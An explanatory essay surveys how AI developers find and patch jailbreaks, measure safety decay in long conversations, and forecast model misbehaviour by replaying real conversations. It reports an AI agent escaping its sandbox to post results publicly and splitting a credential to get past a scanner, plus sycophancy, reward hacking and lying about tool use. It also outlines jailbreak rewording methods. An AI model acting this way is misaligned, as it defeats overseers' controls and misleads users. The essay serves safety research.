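Some jailbreaks take more than one round of training to fix. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier needed two updates to reach its best performance against attacks that reused a fixed template, and more than two for requests in code or in Zulu. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates. A system of three AI agents monitored live traffic for new jailbreaks and for harmful topics that the classifier didn't cover, and used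 what it found to produce the next version.

A developer also has to test its patching process, but it gets few chances to do so if red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many edited versions of any jailbreak the team does find and giving each to a different red-teamer. The developer can then test more reliably whether its updates stop that jailbreak and its variants, but not how long it would need to patch an unrelated one.

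### Bounties in 2026

Developers can also learn about jailbreaks from people outside the company. Besides running its bounty for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic pays other firms to monitor public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks. It also runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed.

OpenAI started a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The programme pays for other failures, such as text on a web page taking control of an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI seeks jailbreaks through private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in GPT-5, and researchers have to apply. In November, OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty to $172,000 for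 exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026), but the increase doesn't help people whose findings a programme excludes.

Independent contests are another way to find jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies. A contest brings in many kinds of attackers, but developers still need to hear about jailbreaks found at other times.

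After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it pays nothing but has much freer terms than the company's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic offered freer terms for cyber jailbreaks because the government intervened, not because those jailbreaks are more dangerous. They want the same terms for weapons-related jailbreaks.

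### Which jailbreaks to fix first

A developer that invites reports will get many about minor jailbreaks and needs a way to rank them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, Anthropic drafted a severity scale based on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks the same technique works for
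- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

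The scale is a flawed guide to what a developer should fix first. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the full score, so a jailbreak's severity rating can rise as soon as someone posts it. A developer that waits for the higher rating will start its repair just as other people start using the jailbreak. The scale also doesn't estimate expected damage, so the developer can't compare a rating directly with a risk threshold like the one in the safety case.

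For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait before someone reads a report. But the promise doesn't limit how long Anthropic can take to confirm a jailbreak or finish the repair, and attackers can use the jailbreak in the meantime. Anthropic has also committed to notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks and sharing the new safeguards for independent testing.

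Anthropic published the scale as an early draft covering only cybersecurity and hoped it would become an industry standard. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed it as the start of a shared framework but were still calling on other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks.

### People who have nowhere to report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe other obstacles for outsiders who want to report a jailbreak, besides the exclusions and confidentiality agreements already mentioned. Searching for harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use, so researchers may fear legal action. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, has contacts at most of the leading companies, but the companies still dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix the jailbreaks.

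Google has said that bounties are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that they could report an answer but not explain the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reasoning because some techniques can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Results from Peng and colleagues support their argument for copied and lightly altered jailbreaks, but less so for attackers who keep adapting.

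Developers may have a legal reason to discourage reports, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. This motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that it explains any particular company's silence.

Confidentiality is useful because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it, but the current agreements are stricter than this requires. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, yet it is unclear whether a bounty participant is allowed to warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful answers and full prompts secret, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately.

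In the long run, they want an independent clearinghouse that receives reports all year, grades them on one scale and notifies every affected company at the same time. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models. That figure would be especially useful because the argument for relying on repair depends on it, and outsiders currently have to rely on what developers tell them.

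Conventional software already has a coordination centre for flaws, CERT/CC, founded in 1988. It receives reports, arranges fixes with the companies and publishes advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

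### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should test them with methods at least as strong as those a misuser could realistically apply, and with the kinds of tools the models will have in use. They should also monitor the models after release, give independent evaluators access and report serious incidents. The code's suggestions for monitoring include bug bounties, reporting channels and watching public forums. These are only examples, so a developer could follow the code without offering a public channel for reporting jailbreaks.

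## How ordinary use departs from test conditions

Most people who use a chatbot never look for a jailbreak. They can still run into failures that the developer's tests missed, because they word requests differently from testers, talk to the model for longer and use a product with features the tests left out.

### The wording of test prompts

Many safety tests draw on public collections of harmful requests. Two of the most widely used are AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (200 in its standard set). *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found these prompts full of phrases such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught", and argues that real attackers rarely state their intentions so openly. If models have learned to refuse such phrases, a high refusal rate may be a poor measure of how they respond to the same request in milder words.

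To find out, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite the prompts. It swapped words that have bad connotations for neutral ones and moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game world, while keeping the malicious aim and the details. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-4o, answered both versions, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers. Any unsafe answer to an original prompt counted as a success, but an unsafe answer to a rewritten prompt counted only if it was also of practical use in the real world.

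| Collection | Success rate, original prompts | Success rate, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The researchers designed the method using the first two collections. They then added StrongREJECT and replaced one Claude model with a newer one to check that the method worked elsewhere. When GPT-5.1 could revise its failed attempts a few times, the success rate reached 90% to 100% on every model.

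A model that passes a safety test can still fail often when the prompts are rewritten. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the original AdvBench prompts, which Golchin and Wetter had cut from 520 to 207 by removing near-copies. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such prompts is at most about 1.4%. Treating all 520 as independent would have lowered that limit to 0.6%. On the rewritten prompts, GPT-4o failed 81% of the time.

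The experiment doesn't show how much of this increase comes from wording alone, because the rewriting also moved requests into fiction, which is itself a familiar jailbreak. Golchin and Wetter also didn't compare the test prompts they analysed with real users' requests. Skilled attackers probably avoid blunt language, but an ordinary person who has never thought about filters may not.

### Longer conversations

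In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues point out that the common collections of test prompts consist mostly of short, single messages in English. Real conversations can go on for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened.

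*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured the decline in three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, for either specialised medical advice or information about building a weapon. A classifier labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe replies.

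| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within six replies, so a fairly short conversation would have revealed the problem. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message can look harmless by itself and still refer back to the harmful request. They suggest that a model's earlier concessions remain in the text it reads and make further concessions more likely.

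These conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the figures for the 51st reply include many conversations that had produced an unsafe reply much earlier. The figures don't show how soon a user would first get a harmful answer. The study also used only two requests, and few ordinary users would keep pressing the same request for 50 messages.

There is less evidence from real users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Romantic declarations and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Long conversations might weaken safeguards, but people might also talk longer to a chatbot that says it loves them.

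A follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating these explanations by varying how much of the earlier conversation models are given. It took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 such users and had newer models reply to the users' messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, compared with 41.1% when models were given 350 more earlier messages. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the baseline appears to include excerpts from too early in a conversation to have 350 earlier messages. For some behaviours, including flattering users and helping them do harm, an extra 100 messages had no detectable effect on frequency.

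Models can become less reliable even when the user has no harmful aim. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models clinical questions and presented the possible answers over several messages instead of all at once. This reduced the models' accuracy and their ability to hold back from wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average, and by up to 65% in some models.

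A user's behavior matters as well as the length of the conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested three models with 50 simulated psychiatric patients. The models first crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the patient followed a fixed progression, but after 4.64 when the patient adapted to the models' replies. Longer text does not always make models more permissive, however. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that AI agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the text grew, and rose in some models. The agents also got worse at their tasks, so the extra refusals may not mean they had become safer.

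#### OpenAI's fixes

OpenAI has reported improvements since its 2025 statement. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

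A model that is already 95% reliable can't improve by 50%, so the May test must have included failures that the October figure didn't capture. OpenAI gave no absolute success rates for May, so outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails. The May update also introduced short notes that record serious warning signs for later conversations, because a request can look harmless without the earlier chat.

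Even a low failure rate could affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had reported 500 million weekly users earlier that year in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.15% of that would be 750,000 people. If 1% of them received an unsafe answer, that would be 7,500 people a week.

#### Long tasks

Long tasks cause similar problems when a model works on its own. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model built to work for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. On one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the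 results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the parts later.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. Checking each action separately would not have been enough, because steps that are acceptable on their own can add up to something the user would have forbidden.

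### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI tried out an update to GPT-4o on real users and still missed its main fault. The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes the evidence it had before release:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good.
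- The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The trial missed the fault because of what OpenAI measured. Unrealistic prompts can't explain the failure, since users sent their own requests. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how people used the model. But the update had also added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. A model trained to get a thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether it gets them through better answers or flattery. Including more users would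 have made the measurement more precise but wouldn't have revealed the fault.

OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

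Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It would also let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. In October, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It had been researching that problem at the time of the April release but hadn't made it part of the release process.

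These changes address the failures OpenAI identified, but the company doesn't say how often expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how many good releases a stricter rule would block. There are signs of progress since then in the *DelusionEval* conversations, where Moore and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 35.5% of GPT-4o's replies and about 21% of GPT-5.4's, although GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than both, also scored about 21%.

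### Testing one version and releasing another

Outside testers often work with a version that differs from the public one. AISI, for instance, tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. It could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards because of the configuration problem described earlier.

Small differences in test setup can change a result considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable configurations. It succeeded 77% of the time with a system message and 47% without one. Changing the conversation template raised the success rate from 77% to 85%, while storing the model's weights less precisely lowered it from 77% to 71%. This attack searches for an exact string of text that works, so ordinary requests may be less sensitive to such details.

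*DelusionEval* makes a comparison closer to ordinary use. About 64% of the original replies in its excerpts came from GPT-4o, and Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the same conversations. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 50.3% of the new ones. The share of replies that helped users do harm fell from 11.7% to 6.7%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the researchers' decision to select conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. A second attempt would tend to look better even with an identical system. But the original chats may also have used a different system prompt, a different version of GPT-4o or memories from other conversations, none of which the new test reproduced. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that their test may underestimate the problem in some real products.

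Successive versions of a model can also behave very differently. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulated runs with Claude Mythos 5 and about 30% with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's findings on the older model may therefore be a poor guide to the newer one. The newer version seems safer, but AISI would also have been unable to detect a change for the worse.

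AISI suggests testing again after significant changes, such as new tools, specialised training or the ability to read longer texts. To follow this advice, a developer has to know in advance which changes are significant, but OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle.

### Learning and memory after release

Developers currently release a trained model with weights that stay fixed until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models instead kept learning from their users, a process researchers call continual learning.

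The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to help with an attack. Some users respond that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually learn to give in to this claim, including when an attacker makes it. The refusal rate measured before release would then no longer apply, even though nobody had deliberately attacked the model.

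This argument is still about the future because, according to the essay, continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models by January 2026. The GPT-4o update gives the argument some indirect support, since training on user ratings probably helped make that model too agreeable. However, OpenAI trained the model before release and could return to the previous version. If a model changed continuously, the developer would first have to work out when the problem began.

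The essay suggests setting a limit on how far a model may drift before someone tests it again, and keeping logs of what it learns. But a model that learns from every interaction could also learn from constant testing, and get better at passing the tests without becoming safer.

Many products already have memory, which adds information from earlier chats to the text the model reads. Memory leaves the weights unchanged, and the essay treats it as a separate, easier problem because a developer can delete a harmful entry. Still, OpenAI saw memory worsen GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

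### Spread between deployed agents

Bad behaviour might also spread from one copy of a model to others. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that companies should plan for this. An agent might adopt a harmful goal only in a rare situation that no test reproduces, such as an unusually ambitious real task. It could then influence other agents through shared code or the internet, or by tampering with their memory files and system prompts.

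Suppose one run in 100,000 goes wrong by itself. A small test would probably miss this, but a million runs in deployment would produce about ten failures. If each bad run also corrupts an average of 0.9 others, the total rises to about 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. If the average is one or more, the total keeps growing until somebody intervenes or no uncorrupted runs remain. Tests that keep runs apart can't measure how many others a bad run corrupts.

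Redwood's observed example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood describes this as a chance character trait that spread during deployment. The GitHub incident at OpenAI is a milder example. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task, found the unauthorised post, used its method and credited it. The method was useful and harmless, but the incident shows that one developer's agent can influence another's through the public internet.

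Neither case involved an agent secretly spreading a long-term goal, which is Redwood's main concern. Redwood considers this quite unlikely with current models because they are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. It expects these limitations to lessen as models improve, so a lack of such incidents so far would be weak evidence that the next model won't do this.

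Redwood found that Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed the danger, while the safety documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Even the Mythos report left the danger out of its overall risk assessment. Redwood wants that assessment to consider whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout deployment, instead of assuming they do.

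## Predicting failures by replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test a new one on real conversations instead of invented inputs. OpenAI does this by having a new model answer messages that users sent to the previous one, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

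### The five steps

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the AI grader that counts each kind, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
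5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a travel itinerary, received one and then asked what the trip would cost. The replay keeps the conversation through that question, and GPT-5.4 writes the next answer. If 30 of 200,000 answers generated this way contain harassment, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.

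The messages are a random sample of real use, so the developer can use their failure rate directly as a forecast, which isn't possible with a failure rate on difficult prompts. The fifth step also lets the developer measure the forecast's error.

The new model writes only one answer per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. A replay can show how the new model behaves late in a long conversation, but not how the conversation would have developed if the new model had written every answer. For example, a model that slowly reinforces a user's delusion might look better in a replay than in use. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

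### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of the last three models, each from conversations with its predecessor. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine involved misalignment, such as inventing the results of a web search.

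Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replays more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the two earlier models retrospectively.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether a replay could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common and which less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over the three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

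Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model scored 0% on those prompts, so the test could not predict any change. Without these three cases, the replay's advantage is much smaller: it was right in nine of the ten remaining cases, and the prompts in seven. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the replay was right eight times and the prompts nine times, little better than chance.

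The forecasts were usually close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

### Comparison with a forecast of no change

It takes much less work to forecast that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than this, but the results did not support it. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

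| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became somewhat more common. For harassment, the old rate was a much better predictor than the replay.

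To combine the categories, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. Let *r* be the real rate, *p* the replay's forecast and *q* the previous model's rate. For rare behaviours, the replay's score minus the score of the no-change forecast is approximately

*r* · ln(*q*/*p*) + *p* − *q*.

A positive result means the replay did worse. The results per 100,000 are +99 for fabricated facts, +56 for calculator hacking and −97 for lying about tools. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out, so the total for all 20 is about +65. The replay did slightly worse overall, even though it did better in 11 categories.

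Williams and colleagues then tested whether the replay's average score was better than chance would explain. If neither method were better, each category's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. They tried every combination of signs, and 66% favoured the replay at least as strongly as the real result did (p = 0.66). The result provides no evidence that the replay beats the no-change forecast, but because a few categories dominate the total, it is also only weak evidence that the two are equally good. The registered data mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

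Yet across all three releases and 20 categories, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation can be high even though the test failed, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000. Any forecast, even one of no change, will correlate well with the real rates if it puts fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom. Using the published GPT-5.4 rates, I calculate a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a no-change forecast based on GPT-5.2's rates.

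The success at predicting direction is also compatible with the failed test, because that success concerns only large changes. The replay came closer to the actual rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold for GPT-5.4, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers divided the categories, since the old rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Before release, a developer doesn't know which group a category will fall into.

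Williams and colleagues also think the replay has a fixed bias, which matters most where little has changed. A developer can reduce such a bias by replaying conversations with both models and multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's. For harassment, the replays gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the correction would have increased the error from 1.2× to about 1.35×.

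### Calculator hacking

The method had both a success and its worst failure with calculator hacking, where a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means the model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

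Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 continue the GPT-5 conversations. An automated search of its answers would have found calculator hacking before the release, although GPT-5 had not behaved this way in the original conversations. Few people writing test prompts by hand would have thought of this failure. The researchers consider this limited evidence that such searches work, because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

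For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the replay predicted a large drop when the rate more than tripled. The 12-out-of-13 result doesn't include this error because it covered only disallowed content. Across all 20 categories, the replay predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

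The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in 2.9 or more of every 100,000 conversations, since one that common should have appeared about 20 times. The conclusion assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times. The second assumption is hard to verify for behaviour nobody has seen before.

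### Where the errors came from

A replay can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the test environment doesn't match the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Let *F* be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and *R* the real rate. Then

*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*).

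*F* and *S* come from the same model in the same test environment, so *F*/*S* measures the effect of changed conversations. *S* and *R* come from the same model and the same population of conversations, so *S*/*R* measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can offset each other, for instance if one doubles the estimate and the other halves it.

Changes in the conversations alone would have produced errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The same was true of most of the other large errors.

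The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate answers differed from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search may return different results weeks later. Calculator hacking involves misusing a tool, so it could plausibly be especially sensitive to such differences.

Changes in the conversations mattered less, perhaps because these releases were only a few months apart and belonged to the same product line. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI also changed the system prompt during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

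OpenAI considers it good news that the environment caused most of the error, since engineers can make an environment more realistic but can't know what users will ask next. That is fair for releases like these, but changes in what users ask could matter much more when a new model's abilities lead people to use it differently.

The same AI graders produce the forecast and the real rate, so comparing the two can't detect errors the graders make in both. If they miss half of all harassment each time, the forecast looks perfect even though both numbers are half what they should be. For misalignment, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, so they could miss more if future models reason less openly.

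### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent, because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, databases and websites. Those files may have changed by the time of the replay. If the developer let an untested model work on live systems, the test could also cause the damage it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the tested model issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real tool would plausibly have given. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

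- the original run, so that the same command can get the same result, including temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can execute commands
- a database of past commands and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

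This is an impressive improvement, but the researchers adjusted the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so another judge might do better. Two endings can also look equally real without being equally likely to contain misbehaviour. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own tasks and found rates of misalignment similar to the real ones. The original run helps less when a new model takes a very different approach, because the simulator then has fewer real responses to copy.

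### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a collection of conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer the last message in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts of real ChatGPT failure rates based on these answers had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

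Forecasts with an average error of 2.44× are accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to show reliably whether a new model is 50% worse than the last. Some errors are also much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11.

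The forecasts were least accurate for failures involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains little such use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, so old conversations can sometimes provoke a failure that none of them contained.

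Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the reasoning affects some failures more than others. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

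A public collection also allows comparisons between companies that can't share their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

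It is unclear what this agreement means, and Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs how models behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

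Auditors could use WildChat to compare models and look for unexpected failures in ordinary chats, but they can't check the accuracy of their forecasts unless the developer publishes its real failure rates. Because WildChat is public, a developer could also train a model on it and so improve the model's results on WildChat without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check newer public collections, including ones with long tasks and tool use, against their private data.

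### Forecasts in later system cards

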